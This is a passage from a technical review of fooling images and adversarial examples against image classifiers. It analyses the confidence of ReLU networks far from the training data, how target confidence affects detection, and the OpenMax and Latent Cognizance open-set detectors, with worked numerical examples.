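The same 100 steps produced lower confidence on smaller networks trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Confidence reached only about 35% to 52% on an MNIST network and 29% to 54% on a CIFAR-10 network, and it ended between 46% and 78% on an MNIST network with one-bit weights. The MNIST images looked like plausible pen strokes. Galloway and colleagues conclude that strong regularisation removes much of the space in which meaningless images get high confidence.

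The low confidence is weaker support for this than it seems. Weight decay tends to shrink the gaps between logits for every image, so the network may give noise low confidence only because it gives all images low confidence. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 56% of ordinary test images correctly. The 100 steps may also have been too few, since pixel evolution on AlexNet looked weak until Gupta and colleagues gave it more queries. A search that continued until it reached α = 0.9 or clearly stopped improving would have shown whether high confidence was unreachable or just took more steps. The resemblance to real digits is better evidence, because smaller logit gaps alone would not produce it.

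### Why scaling an image raises confidence

If pixel values have no upper limit, inputs can reach any target confidence α below 1 in a large family of networks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from linear layers and ReLUs, which are units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

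Take any image x, multiply all its pixel values by a factor s, and let s grow. The image moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and later return to it, and because there are only finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one for good. From then on, the logits are

$$a_k(sx) = s\,(w_k \cdot x) + b_k$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and the constant for class k in that last region. The gap between two classes is then s times a fixed number, plus a constant, so it grows without limit. The class with the largest $w_k \cdot x$ pulls away from all the others, and its probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region, and it allows for exceptional images on which two classes tie.

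Suppose the leading class's logit gains 0.2 on each of nine equal rivals for every unit of s, and the constants are zero. The class reaches 99.99% confidence when its lead is 11.4, at s = 57. Dividing all logits by 10 before the softmax, a common way to make a classifier less overconfident, would only raise this to s = 570.

Unbounded scaling can't fully explain fooling images, however. Pixel values are bounded, and doubling a half-bright pixel already makes it white, so the theorem does not directly apply to valid images. It also guarantees only that some class will win, while the maker of a fooling image wants a particular one. And it does not cover ViT-B/16, which uses smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs but was still easy to fool.

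Hein and colleagues also tried the construction on uniform noise, raising s until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median s over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, which put most of the inputs outside the valid range. When they cut the excess values back to the maximum, the network was still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset.

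The second result matters more for fooling images because its inputs are valid pictures. But the theorem does not explain it, since a clipped image is no longer a scaled copy of the original. Scaling uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the picture becomes mostly white with darker specks. The test shows that ordinary ReLU networks are very confident about such pictures.

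### Whether confidence makes an image easier to detect

Published results on the effect of target confidence seem to contradict each other, and nearly all concern adversarial images. SafetyNet, the system of Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, records which ReLUs in the network's late layers are active and compares the pattern with those from its training examples. Adversarial images with high confidence in the wrong class had more abnormal patterns and were easier to detect. DeepFool images, which barely cross the decision boundary, were sometimes hard to detect.

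The same trade-off appeared when Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth built detector-aware attacks on CIFAR-10. The classifier's mean confidence was only 69% to 75% on images made to pass SafetyNet's detector, compared with 95% on ordinary images. They therefore added a second rule, which rejects an image if the second most likely class has more than a quarter of the top class's probability. To pass, the top class's logit must exceed the second's by at least ln 4, or about 1.4. This rule rejected 44% to 63% of the attack images and 7% of the ordinary ones.

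The trade-off was much weaker with a different detector, a small neural network attached to the classifier. Two of the four attacks passed it with a mean confidence of about 96%, and the second rule then rejected only 4% to 6% of their images. The trade-off between being confident and looking normal therefore depends partly on the detector. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found a very strong trade-off with a detector that measures how densely training images surround an input's internal representation. Images from a detector-aware attack could pass this detector with κ at 0, but none passed with κ at 5.

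Other detectors do worse on images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner tested a defence that blurs each image slightly before classifying it. Blurring removed the wrong label from 80% of the low-confidence adversarial images. High-confidence images could keep their wrong labels after blurring, but they needed about three times as much distortion.

*DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern for defences that run the network with small arithmetic errors and flag an image if its label changes. Most of these defences detected fewer than half of the high-confidence adversarial images. Confidence here is the number of standard deviations by which the top logit exceeds the average logit, and "high" means above 8. This measure has no fixed relation to α, because multiplying every logit by ten would leave it unchanged but push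 the softmax probability towards 1.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) made the most detailed measurements, in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. They studied a detector based on how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours are distributed inside the network. For each κ, they trained and tested the detector on images from the same attack at that κ, which should have favoured it. On CIFAR-10, it detected 89% of the adversarial images at κ = 0, 65% at κ = 10 and 40% at κ = 40. On MNIST, the rate fell from 59% to 31% at κ = 30 and then rose to 49%. Training on a mixture of confidence levels did not help, and detection stayed below 45% throughout.

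*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got past the same kind of detector with an attack that didn't take the detector into account. The attack made adversarial images that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered test images. In *ML-LOO* (2019), Yang, Chen and colleagues found that several other detectors failed on attacks of mixed confidence. They suggest that these detectors' descriptions of adversarial images hold only near the border between classes.

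These findings are compatible because the detectors measure different things. Blurring and arithmetic errors test whether a label is stable. A disturbance that shifts the lead by up to 3 can change the label when the lead is 2 but not when it is 10. SafetyNet and the density test check whether the network's internal state looks normal, and the further a search pushes the logits, the more likely that state is to fall outside the range of ordinary images.

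Both effects appear within a single defence in *MagNet* (2017). It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary images, and rejects any input that the autoencoder reproduces badly. If the input passes, the classifier receives the reproduction instead of the original, which often restores the right label. On CIFAR-10, with κ from 0 to 100, this repair corrected most of the low-confidence adversarial images, and the detector rejected most of the high-confidence ones. The defence did less well at intermediate levels, where the repair had begun to fail and the detector was not yet effective, but it still corrected or rejected more than 80% of the images at every level. The attack took no account of the defence, and *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) later showed that an attacker who knows about MagNet can defeat it.

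The internal-state explanation does not predict every result. The neighbour-distance detector also uses the network's internal state, yet it lost accuracy as κ rose. A possible reason, according to Yang and colleagues, is that signs of uncertainty about a confident adversarial image may remain in the middle layers after disappearing from the output. Their method failed on mixed confidence levels when it used only the output, and improved when they included the middle layers. *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018) reports a detector whose performance stayed steady for κ from 0 to 40, with recall above 80% on MNIST and above 95% on CIFAR-10.

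Two features of these experiments limit what we can learn from them about α. First, confidence rises with the size of the perturbation, as *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (2021) points out, so a detector may be reacting to the larger change and not to the confidence. Second, most of the κ settings produce probabilities above any α in common use. With ten classes, a lead of 10 over the runner-up already guarantees a probability of at least 99.96%, and settings of 20, 30 and 40 all round to 100%. The measurements therefore reveal little about the difference between 0.9 and 0.9999.

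### The missing test on fooling images

We have found no experiment through 2026 that varies the target confidence α for fooling images and records how often an open-set classifier rejects them. Such an experiment would take little compute, because a single search passes through 50%, 90%, 99% and 99.99% confidence. Saving the image at each point would give a matched set from the same noise and target class.

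Evidence from photographs suggests that rejection might not rise or fall steadily with α. AlexNet's median confidence on correctly classified photographs was 86.7%, equivalent to a logit lead of 8.8 over 999 equal rivals. By this rough measure, a fooling image stopped at 90% confidence has about the same lead as a typical photograph, and one pushed to 99.99% has nearly twice as much. A detector that compares logits with those of ordinary photographs might then reject the more confident image more easily. This is a guess, because a real class's rivals do not have equal logits and the lead does not determine the logits' absolute level.

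The closest existing comparison has only two points. Hein and colleagues measured the confidence of ordinary networks on smoothed random noise, and again after a search had changed each pixel value by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible in any class. They used the largest softmax probability as the detector and treated low values as suspicious. The table gives mean confidence and the area under the ROC curve, both in per cent.

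| Network trained on | Confidence, test images | Confidence, noise | Confidence, noise after search | ROC area, noise | ROC area, noise after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 46.3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | 98.0 | 72.0 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 82.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 61.4 | 100.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 |

The collapse is close to inevitable, because the search maximised the same number that the detector used. An area near zero means that the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. The classifier was more confident on the altered noise than on nearly all the real images, so a rule that rejected images for having *too* much confidence would have caught most of the noise. Stopping the search at about 95% confidence on CIFAR-10, close to the average for real test images, would probably have defeated both rules.

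## OpenMax tested on 15,000 fooling images

OpenMax uses all of an image's logits, not only its highest softmax probability. Bendale and Boult designed it to replace the softmax step in a trained classifier. They tested it on AlexNet with fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues made by evolution and gradient ascent.

Photographs of the same class tend to produce similar logits. If an image's logits differ from those typical of its highest-scoring classes, OpenMax moves part of those classes' scores to an extra class, "unknown".

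### A model of each class

OpenMax first runs the training photographs through AlexNet and keeps the ones AlexNet labels correctly. For each class, it averages the logits of these photographs into a mean activation vector, a list of 1,000 numbers. The vector for "hammerhead shark" holds the average scores of hammerhead photographs for "hammerhead shark", "great white shark", "scuba diver", "baseball" and every other class.

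OpenMax then measures how far each correctly labelled photograph lies from its class's mean. The distance combines Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Because the logits scatter more widely for some classes than for others, OpenMax fits a separate curve for each class, using the class's 20 largest distances. In one class that Bendale and Boult use as an example, AlexNet labelled 1,224 of 1,300 training photographs correctly, so the 20 farthest make up 1.6% of the correctly labelled photographs.

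The curve is a Weibull distribution, which comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. It turns a distance d into the probability that an image is an outlier for class j:

$$P_j(d) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^{\beta_j}\right)$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the distance at which the outlier probability starts to rise from 0, $\sigma_j$ sets how slowly it rises, and $\beta_j$ sets the shape of the curve. With $\tau_j = 20$, $\sigma_j = 5$ and $\beta_j = 2$, a distance of 22 gives an outlier probability of 0.15, and a distance of 30 gives 0.98.

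The AlexNet software processes ten crops of every picture. OpenMax keeps a separate mean and curve for each crop of each class, which makes 10,000 curves in all.

### From logits to a score for "unknown"

A new image goes through six steps:

1. Rank the classes by logit and take the top M. Bendale and Boult used M = 10.
2. For each of these classes, measure the distance from the image's logits to the class's mean activation vector, and read the outlier probability $P_j$ off the class's curve.
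3. Reduce each of these logits according to its outlier probability and its rank.
4. Add up everything that step 3 removed. The sum is the logit for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the 1,001 scores.
6. Average the probabilities over the ten crops. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the winning class has a probability below a threshold θ.

For the class at rank i, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\hat{a}_j = a_j\left(1 - \frac{M-i}{M}\,P_j\right), \qquad \hat{a}_0 = \sum_{j \in \text{top } M} (a_j - \hat{a}_j)$$

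The fraction (M − i)/M is the rank weight. With M = 10, it falls from 0.9 for the top class to 0 for the tenth, because Bendale and Boult expected the distances to be meaningful only for the first few ranks.

For example, suppose M = 3 and the logits are 10, 4 and 2, so the rank weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Ordinary softmax gives the top class a probability of 99.7%. The table shows OpenMax's output for an image far from the class means and for one close to them.

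| | Far from the means | Close to the means |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier probabilities | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Reduced logits | 3.67, 2.80, 2.00 | 9.67, 3.93, 2.00 |
| Logit for "unknown" | 7.53 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "unknown" | 97% | 0.01% |
| Probability of the top class | 2% | 99.6% |

These formulas follow the restatement by Katanyukul and Nakjai. The original article prints a different one, in which the share of the logit that a class keeps is

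$$\omega_j = 1 - \frac{M-i}{M}\,\exp\left(-\left(\frac{\lVert x-\tau_j\rVert}{\sigma_j}\right)^{\beta_j}\right)$$

The exponential is large for an image near the class mean and small for one far away, so the printed formula cuts the logits of images that fit their class and leaves outliers almost untouched. In the example above, the results would swap, with the far image getting 99.6% for its top class and the close one 97% for "unknown". The formula also subtracts the curve's starting point from the image itself instead of from a distance. It is almost certainly a misprint, because Bendale and Boult's surrounding text describes scaling the Weibull probability of the distance, as the restatement does, and the printed rule could not have produced the results they report. Anyone who codes OpenMax from the article alone will get a detector that tends to reject images that fit their class and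 accept outliers.

With the correct formula, OpenMax can reject a photograph that fits its top class perfectly, because the score for "unknown" is a sum over several classes, while each known class has only its own logit. Suppose the top class keeps a logit of 15, but the next three classes have logits of 12, 11 and 10 and outlier probabilities of 0.9. With M = 10, these three classes add 21 to the "unknown" score, which then exceeds 15, so OpenMax rejects the photograph. Similar classes should have similar means, which makes such a case less likely.

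The threshold θ in step 6 can catch unknown inputs that the outlier test misses. An unfamiliar fish may produce logits that resemble the hammerhead pattern but are lower overall, and these may still be too close to the mean to count as an outlier. In that case, low probability is the only sign that the fish is unknown.

### Set-up and results

The test used 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 were ImageNet validation photographs of the 1,000 known classes. Another 15,000 were photographs from 360 classes that were in the 2010 version of ImageNet but not in the 2012 version used to train AlexNet. The last 15,000 were fooling images, 15 for each known class.

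Bendale and Boult chose the threshold θ using training photographs and a sample of unknown-class photographs. They used no fooling images, which makes the result on fooling images more convincing. Their choice of 20 distances per class is less clearly independent of the fooling images. They attribute it to held-out data in the main article, but in the supplement they justify it with scores on validation, unknown-class and fooling images.

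The main measure is an F-measure over all 80,000 images. Correct labels on validation photographs count as true positives and wrong labels as false positives. Every unknown-class or fooling image that the system accepts counts as a false negative. Most researchers would call an accepted fooling image a false positive, but this doesn't affect the score because the F-measure weighs both kinds of error equally. The definition doesn't specify how to count a validation photograph that the system rejects.

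OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595. Bendale and Boult report that this was 4.3% better than softmax with the best threshold and 12.3% better than plain AlexNet, which rejects nothing. They equate these gains to 3,450 and 9,847 more images handled correctly.

It is unclear exactly what these percentages measure. The two counts are 4.3% and 12.3% of 80,000, which suggests that the percentages measure ordinary accuracy, but they also roughly fit a relative gain in F-measure. AlexNet labels about 57.1% of validation photographs correctly, so without rejection it would have 28,550 true positives, 21,450 false positives and 30,000 false negatives. That gives an F-measure of 0.53, and 0.595 is about 13% higher. If the counts are real tallies, OpenMax handled about 38,400 of the 80,000 images correctly, or 48%.

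The other comparison was with the 1-vs-set machine, an earlier method from Scheirer and colleagues that encloses each class between two parallel planes, where a linear classifier uses only one. Trained on AlexNet's logits, it scored 0.407, well below plain AlexNet's 0.53, so it was a weak baseline. The important comparison is with thresholded softmax, which OpenMax beat by a modest margin over the whole test set.

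However, the overall score is a poor measure of how well OpenMax detects fooling images, because it also depends heavily on AlexNet's mistakes on known classes and on the photographs of unknown classes. Bendale and Boult also plotted detection separately for the two kinds of unknown input, and OpenMax did much better on fooling images than on photographs of unknown classes. They show the rates as curves and do not state a figure for either. The table illustrates the difference with a few individual images, listing the probability of the named class before and after OpenMax.

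| Image | Class | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real baseball | baseball | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fooling image | baseball | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rocks | baseball | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Real hammerhead | hammerhead | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Fooling image | hammerhead | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Another fish | hammerhead | 0.25 | 0.10 |

OpenMax left the real photographs' scores unchanged and reduced the fooling images' scores to zero. It hardly changed the score of the rocks, but 0.17 is low enough to fall below the rejection threshold. No threshold on the softmax scores could accept both real photographs and reject both fooling images.

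### The price in known images

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with Weibull curves fitted to 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50 distances per class, a number they call the tail size. OpenMax detected more fooling images and unknown classes as the tail size grew, but above 20 it also rejected so many validation photographs that the F-measure fell. This is probably because a larger tail includes photographs closer to the mean, so the curve starts at a shorter distance and OpenMax rejects more images at moderate distances.

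The number of top classes mattered less. Using ten worked better than using five, but going beyond ten changed almost nothing, probably because lower-ranked classes have small logits, so reducing them has little effect. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026), which uses OpenMax as a benchmark for recognising radio transmitters, describes OpenMax's performance as highly dependent on settings such as the tail size.

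Even at its best settings, OpenMax got some images of known classes wrong that softmax had classified correctly. AlexNet with softmax correctly labelled a photograph of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, with 99.91% confidence, but OpenMax rejected it. OpenMax also changed a correct "police van" (65%) to "ambulance" (45%), which can happen because it reduces each logit by a different amount. It failed to reject a subway train, an unknown class, and labelled it "streetcar" with 64% confidence, compared with 52% from softmax. Subway trains look much like streetcars, and Bendale and Boult say such resemblances are why OpenMax was so much worse at detecting unknown classes than fooling images.

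AlexNet had mislabelled many of the photographs that OpenMax rejected, especially those with several objects, so rejecting them did not lose a correct label. One training photograph labelled "agama", a lizard, also contained a jeep. OpenMax rejected "agama" for the whole picture, but accepted "agama" for one crop and "jeep" for another.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, judge that, as a general open-set method, OpenMax did not turn out much better than a good closed-set classifier. Boult is a co-author, so this is partly a judgement on his own method. In van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, the best results on ImageNet came from methods that, unlike OpenMax, use the length of the network's feature vector, at least when training had not deliberately altered that length.

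Both verdicts concern photographs, so neither establishes how well OpenMax rejects fooling images. They may also concern slightly different algorithms. Bendale and Boult computed their means from AlexNet's last layer, the logits, and called it the penultimate layer because softmax comes after it. Van den Bergh and colleagues list OpenMax as a method that works on the features one layer earlier, before the network combines them into class scores.

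### Why fooling images stand out

A real photograph produces high logits for related classes as well as its own. A hammerhead photograph, for example, also gets high scores for other sharks, whales and large fish, and low ones for birds and baseballs. Bendale and Boult argue that a search for a fooling image disturbs this pattern because it raises the target class's probability without giving related classes their usual scores. It can even lower those scores, since that also raises the target's probability.

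In an invented example with four classes (hammerhead, great white, tiger shark and baseball), the mean activation vector for "hammerhead" is (15, 12, 11, 1). A real photograph with logits (14, 11, 11, 2) is a Euclidean distance of 1.7 from this mean, and softmax gives "hammerhead" 91%. A fooling image with logits (16, 2, 1, 1) gets more than 99.99%, but its distance is 14.2. The low scores for the other two sharks explain both the high confidence and the large distance.

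This suggests that high confidence can itself be a sign of a fooling image. The real hammerhead in the table above got only 57% from softmax, presumably because much of the rest went to other sharks, and a fooling image can hardly reach 98% without lowering the scores for those classes. High confidence should therefore be a weaker sign for a class with few similar classes. "Baseball" seems to be such a class, as the real baseball got 94%, yet OpenMax also reduced the confidence for the baseball fooling image to zero.

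Bendale and Boult support the explanation mainly by displaying the logits of example images for four classes. Many of the fooling images show wide regions of very low logits. This fits the explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that fooling images have unusually high or low logits overall. In the supplement, OpenMax did only marginally worse with cosine distance alone, which ignores the overall size of the logits, than with the combined distance. That result counts somewhat against the simpler explanation, but it is weak evidence because the F-measure covered the whole test, not just fooling images. Comparing rejection rates between classes with many related classes and classes with few would be a more direct test.

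To get past OpenMax, a fooling image would need a high score for its target class and plausible scores for the other 999. Bendale and Boult hoped that any image meeting all these constraints would also look like the target class to people. But the fooling images they tested were generated to fool plain AlexNet, a year before OpenMax existed, so the search that produced them did not optimize for these constraints. Later attacks targeted the class models directly.

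### What the theorem covers

Bendale and Boult also prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, which plain softmax does not. The proof relies on a compact abating probability, which must fall as an input moves away from the known data, so the inputs that score above a threshold occupy a limited region.

The proof starts from the Weibull probability of being an outlier, which rises with distance from the class mean, so the probability of belonging to the class falls. Bendale and Boult had already shown in *Towards Open World Recognition* that a threshold on sums of such decreasing functions can limit open space risk. They argue that OpenMax's final probabilities are a weighted transformation that preserves this property.

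The theorem limits risk measured in the space of logits, not in the space of pixels. AlexNet reduces 154,587 pixel values to 1,000 logits, so many different pictures must have nearly the same logits, and some of them may look like static. If a picture's logits are close to the hammerhead mean, OpenMax will accept it as a hammerhead, however far it is from any photograph of one. The theorem also doesn't give a rejection rate, and it doesn't extend to cosine distance alone, because two vectors can point in the same direction and still be far apart.

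Even within logit space, the argument works only if the top logits are positive. Of the two images with 90% confidence in the earlier example, the first had a logit of 15 for the target class and 5.9 for every other class, and the second had 2 and −7.1. If both are certain outliers for all ten top classes, OpenMax gives the first a logit of 34.7 for "unknown" and rejects it. For the second, the other classes' negative logits bring the logit for "unknown" down to −23.8, and the target class keeps a probability of 49%. As the other classes' logits fall further, the distance grows without limit while the target's probability approaches 1.

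The two fooling images whose scores OpenMax lowered to 0.00 evidently did not have such logits, and the problem may be rare for AlexNet. But the guarantee still depends on a condition that the theorem leaves out.

### Near and far target classes

Bendale and Boult left adversarial images out of the experiment. They argue that the outcome would depend mostly on which pairs of classes they chose, and they knew of "no meaningful distribution" for choosing them. OpenMax would probably accept an adversarial image that turns a hammerhead into a great white shark, because the two classes have similar mean activation vectors. It would probably reject one that turns a hammerhead into a baseball, because the image's logits would still show traces of a shark.

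The four invented classes show this too. Suppose the mean for "great white" is (12, 15, 12, 1) and the mean for "baseball" is (1, 1, 0, 16). An altered hammerhead photograph with logits (13, 14, 11, 1) is labeled "great white" and is only 1.7 from that class's mean. Another, with logits (12, 10, 9, 14), is labeled "baseball" with 86% confidence but is 16.9 from the baseball mean. The second distance is large only because the perturbation left the shark scores high. A search that also lowered those scores would bring the image closer to the baseball mean.

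The article contains one adversarial image, a hammerhead altered so that AlexNet labels it "scuba diver". OpenMax gave "unknown" a probability of 49% and rejected the image. After a slight blur, OpenMax labelled it "hammerhead" with a probability of 79%, so in this case the rejection was a step towards the right answer. But Bendale and Boult report a softmax confidence of only 32% for "scuba diver". An ordinary threshold of 0.4 would also have rejected this image, and it would have accepted the real hammerhead at 57%. The example therefore doesn't show that OpenMax can detect an adversarial image when the network is 90% confident in the target class.

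Bendale and Boult's reason for leaving out adversarial images is only partly convincing. Fooling images have no natural distribution either, and the test used a collection that another group had made. Bendale and Boult had calculated the distances between the mean activation vectors of all 1,000 classes, so they could have reported rejection rates separately for near and far targets. Instead they predicted that if the original and target classes are a random pair, most adversarial images will cross a large distance between classes, and OpenMax is likely to reject them.

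## Noise and photographs compared on the same detectors

Katanyukul and Nakjai made the comparison that Bendale and Boult had left out. They generated 15,000 fooling images and 15,000 adversarial images with the same search, run against AlexNet until the target class's probability exceeded 0.9. The only difference was the base image, which was random noise for the fooling images and a photograph drawn at random from the other 999 classes for the adversarial images. They tested both sets on OpenMax and on Latent Cognizance, a much simpler detector that rejects an image when a sum computed from its logits is too low.

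Both detectors rejected more than 90% of the fooling images, but neither was very good at detecting the adversarial ones. The two results use different measures, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

### From softmax to a sum over logits

The same two researchers had devised Latent Cognizance for software that reads Thai finger spelling. Nakjai and Katanyukul (2021) explain in *Automatic Hand Sign Recognition* that a hand passes through meaningless postures between signs, and a softmax classifier has to label each posture as a sign.

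Their derivation treats the softmax output $p_k$ as the probability of class k given the picture x and given s, the condition that x belongs to one of the K known classes. The definition of conditional probability then gives

$$p_k = p(k \mid x, s) = \frac{p(k, s \mid x)}{\sum_i p(i, s \mid x)}$$

Softmax has the same form, with $e^{a_k}$ where this formula has $p(k, s \mid x)$. The denominator on the right is what a detector needs. It adds up the probabilities of all the known classes, so it equals $p(s \mid x)$, the probability that the picture belongs to any of them. Nakjai and Katanyukul therefore look for a function g that makes $g(a_k)$ proportional to $p(k, s \mid x)$, and they use the sum as a score:

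$$S(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g(a_k) \propto p(s \mid x)$$

In the exponential version, $g(a) = e^a$. In the cubic version, $g(a) = a^3$.

The assumption that training makes softmax probabilities conditional on s has good support. Nakjai, Ponsawat and Katanyukul (2021), in *Latent Cognizance*, tested it on artificial data with known probabilities. They drew points in a plane from four overlapping clusters and trained a small network on three of the clusters. The softmax outputs matched the conditional probabilities with a mean squared error below 0.002 in all five set-ups. The error against the unconditional probabilities was 0.004 when the fourth cluster made up 10% of the data and 0.188 when it made up 94%, as expected for a network that had never received a point from that cluster.

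The step from the ratio to the sum has much less behind it. If the two ratios are equal for every class, all that follows is

$$e^{a_k} = C(x)\,p(k, s \mid x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_k e^{a_k} = C(x)\,p(s \mid x)$$

The factor C(x) is the same for every class but may differ from picture to picture. The exponential score tracks $p(s \mid x)$ only if C(x) is roughly constant. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The training loss depends only on those probabilities, so ordinary training doesn't keep C(x) constant. Nakjai and colleagues could have used the artificial data to check directly whether the sum followed $p(s \mid x)$, but they compared only the softmax outputs with the true probabilities.

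Nakjai and Katanyukul did not derive the cubic version. They tried five functions on the hand signs and found that the cube worked best. It cannot be literally correct, because logits of 2, 1 and 0.1 would then give the top class a probability of 0.89, while softmax gives 0.66, and a negative logit would mean a negative probability. Its advantage was also small. In separating 1,122 images of meaningless postures from real signs, the cubic version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.929, compared with 0.920 for the exponential version and 0.921 for the highest logit alone. They acknowledge that their theory "only partially agrees with the experimental results".

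### Equal probabilities with different sums

Even if C(x) is not constant, the sum contains information that softmax discards. For example, suppose two images have logits (9, 0, 0) and (2, −7, −7). The second set is the first with 7 subtracted from every value.

| | Logits (9, 0, 0) | Logits (2, −7, −7) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability of the top class | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Sum of exponentials | 8,105 | 7.39 |
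| Natural logarithm of that sum | 9.00 | 2.00 |
| Sum of cubes | 729 | −678 |

A threshold on softmax confidence cannot separate these images, whereas Latent Cognizance can accept the first and reject the second. Doing so is justified only if known images have higher logits than unknown ones, which has to be tested by experiment.

Many more researchers know the exponential version in another form. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed rejecting images with a high energy, defined as

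$$E(x) = -T \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{a_k / T}$$

They found that the temperature T could stay at 1. The negative energy is then the logarithm of the exponential Latent Cognizance score. Taking logarithms preserves the order of positive numbers, so the two scores rank any set of images identically, and every threshold on one has an equivalent on the other. Evidence about the energy score is therefore also evidence about exponential Latent Cognizance.

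That evidence is fairly good for unaltered photographs. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, so the first sum was about 59 times the second. Liu and colleagues also set thresholds that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Averaged over six datasets of unfamiliar pictures, 51.0% passed the threshold for softmax confidence and 33.0% passed the threshold for energy. For CIFAR-100 the improvement was smaller, from 80.4% to 73.6%. The average area under the ROC curve on CIFAR-10 rose by only one percentage point, and it fell for house numbers and for textures.

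Liu and colleagues describe the energy score as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the images. For an ordinary classifier, that claim needs the same assumption about C(x). *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses the sum as a model of how common an image is, and explicitly notes that shifting all the logits changes this density. One remedy is to train the network so that the level of the logits carries meaning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their network by penalizing known images whose energy was too high and images from a large outside collection whose energy was too low. The share of unfamiliar pictures wrongly accepted as known fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. Katanyukul and Nakjai used AlexNet without any such fine-tuning.

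Researchers still work with the energy score. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) splits it into the highest logit and a remainder from the other classes. With T at 1, the remainder depends only on the softmax confidence:

$$\ln \sum_k e^{a_k} = a_{\max} - \ln p_{\max}$$

The remainder is 0.105 at a confidence of 0.9 and shrinks to zero as confidence approaches 1. Every image from Katanyukul and Nakjai's search has a confidence above 0.9, so the logarithm of its exponential score is within about 0.11 of the target class's logit. On these images, exponential Latent Cognizance is in effect a threshold on the target class's logit alone.

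### Results with noise as the base

Katanyukul and Nakjai combined the fooling images with 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs of known classes and between 15,120 and 108,000 photographs from 360 unknown classes. They made four mixes by varying only the number of unknown-class photographs. They inspected all the fooling images by eye and ran OpenMax with the default settings of Bendale and Boult's software.

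The table gives the results for OpenMax and for exponential Latent Cognizance. The percentages come from the counts that Katanyukul and Nakjai report.

| Known photographs in the mix | Detector | Fooling images accepted | Known photographs rejected | Unknown-class photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | OpenMax | 1,315 (8.8%) | 51.0% | 26.2% |
| 62.5% | Latent Cognizance | 646 (4.3%) | 27.8% | 56.3% |
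| 50.0% | OpenMax | 1,090 (7.3%) | 51.8% | 25.4% |
| 50.0% | Latent Cognizance | 4 (0.03%) | 43.0% | 35.0% |
| 33.3% | OpenMax | 297 (2.0%) | 57.6% | 20.0% |
| 33.3% | Latent Cognizance | 0 | 52.1% | 23.8% |
| 28.8% | OpenMax | 224 (1.5%) | 58.4% | 19.4% |
| 28.8% | Latent Cognizance | 0 | 55.5% | 20.5% |

The fooling images and the known photographs were the same in every mix, so OpenMax accepted fewer fooling images in the last mix than in the first only because its threshold was stricter. For each mix, Katanyukul and Nakjai chose the threshold with the best overall score, which is the average of an F-measure for labelling known classes and another for rejecting everything else. When more of the images are unknown, rejecting more images improves this score.

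This also means they tuned the thresholds on the test images, including the fooling images. In the first mix, fooling images made up half of the images the detectors should have rejected, so the best threshold had to catch most of them. Bendale and Boult had set their threshold without any fooling images, which is a harder test.

Both methods rejected many known photographs. In the first mix, OpenMax rejected 51% of them and Latent Cognizance 28%. In the last mix, they rejected 58% and 55%. Many of these rejections did no harm, because AlexNet would have mislabelled the photograph anyway. Without rejection, it labels roughly 28,550 of the 50,000 correctly. In the first mix, Latent Cognizance accepted 24,527 photographs with the right label, so it lost about 4,000 correct answers, while OpenMax lost about 8,600. In the last mix, each lost around 11,000, nearly four in ten of the correct answers.

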